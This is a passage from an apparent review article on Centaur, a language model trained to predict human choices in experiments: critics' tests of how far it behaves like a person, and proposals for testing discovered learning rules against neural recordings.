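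Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and as a stand-in for participants when planning experiments. Critics have disputed both claims.

### Predicting the next choice or behaving like a person

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a sequence of choices. Suppose a person chooses A for 50 trials and then, after the rewards reverse, B for 50. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulation that follows this rule never switches.

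Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap in Centaur. In a reversal task, it switched only weakly when it played alone, and in some runs not at all. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people when the sorting rule changed.

Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur in this way, and their results partly answer the criticism. When Centaur played the horizon task alone, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and seemed to explore deliberately about as much as they did. But Binz and colleagues and their critics measured different things. A simulated player can earn as much as a person while choosing differently from trial to trial, so matching the average score is not enough to make Centaur a reliable stand-in for participants.

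Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four without the instructions, and also when given a false instruction to always answer J. When it received only the earlier choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the task.

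The test with only earlier choices supports this best, because it shows that habits such as repeating or alternating can be enough to beat the cognitive models. The false instruction is weaker evidence, because Centaur was built to predict participants' choices, and their earlier choices showed that they were not following that instruction. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the full text, so it did use some of the information that the tests left out.

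Science's news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) describes tests by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. They could also get it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers concludes that nobody can trust it beyond its training data. In the same report, Binz says researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, or to develop new theories.

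A more basic objection is that Centaur provides no mechanism for the behaviour it predicts. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same approach could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not they came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions how much matching human behaviour reveals about the mind. Binz and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they describe turning the model into a theory as the next step.

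In one example, participants chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

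Suppose only the best expert rates A positively, and only the second and third rate B positively. Counting positive ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. Weighting the experts by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst, gives A 1 and B 0.75. Averaging the two methods reduces B's lead from 1 to 0.375, so the model predicts that more people will choose A than counting alone would. Centaur helped the researchers find this blended rule but does not itself explain people's choices. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the blended rule scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the strict rule 181.7. The result is promising, but the researchers developed and scored the rule on the same small group of participants.

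### Whether the rule is in the brain

A rule that predicts every choice might still not be the one the brain uses, because the feature fallacy applies to learning rules too. With suitable updates, a brain that stored the sum and difference of the two Q-values would make exactly the same choices as one that stored them separately. A disentangled network would tend to learn the separate values because updating each one requires less information. Separate values are easier to interpret, but the fact that the network learns them is not evidence that neurons store them.

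The discovered rules make predictions about neurons. In the monkey data, the earlier model gave a new image a bonus that faded as the monkey learned the image's value. Kasenberg and colleagues found nine programs, eight of which tracked novelty separately from value. If these eight are right, some neural activity should follow novelty even when value changes at a different rate. Ji-An and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, and Kasenberg and colleagues all leave tests of such predictions to future work.

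Other researchers have compared neural recordings with networks fitted to behaviour, but less specifically. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors of people and animals as well as their correct answers. The networks' activity matched qualitative features that other researchers had reported in macaque neurons. This is encouraging because the networks were trained only on behaviour, but the features were already known, and other mechanisms might also produce them.

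Binz and colleagues used Centaur's hidden activity to predict fMRI recordings from 94 people doing a two-stage task. It predicted them better than Llama's did, and much better than the variables of a cognitive model. The advantage over Llama suggests that training on choices added information related to brain activity during the task. The advantage over the cognitive model is less informative, because the regression had far more features to combine when it used Centaur. Neither result identifies a variable that the brain stores.

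A sharper test would use trials on which two rules predict similar choices but different internal values. After an unrewarded choice in the earlier example, the classical rule gives a value of 0.56 and the drift found by Ji-An and colleagues gives 0.68. Experimenters could check which value neural activity follows in sessions that were not used to find the rule. Because values and neural activity both change slowly, they can correlate by chance, so experimenters should also compare the recordings with values from unrelated sessions.

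Silencing neurons would test whether the signal affects the animal's choices. Miller and colleagues propose setting one variable in the network to zero on selected trials and predicting how the choices should change. If silencing a group of neurons on the same trials produced the predicted change and left the effects of the other variables intact, there would be evidence for the rule beyond the choices it was inferred from.
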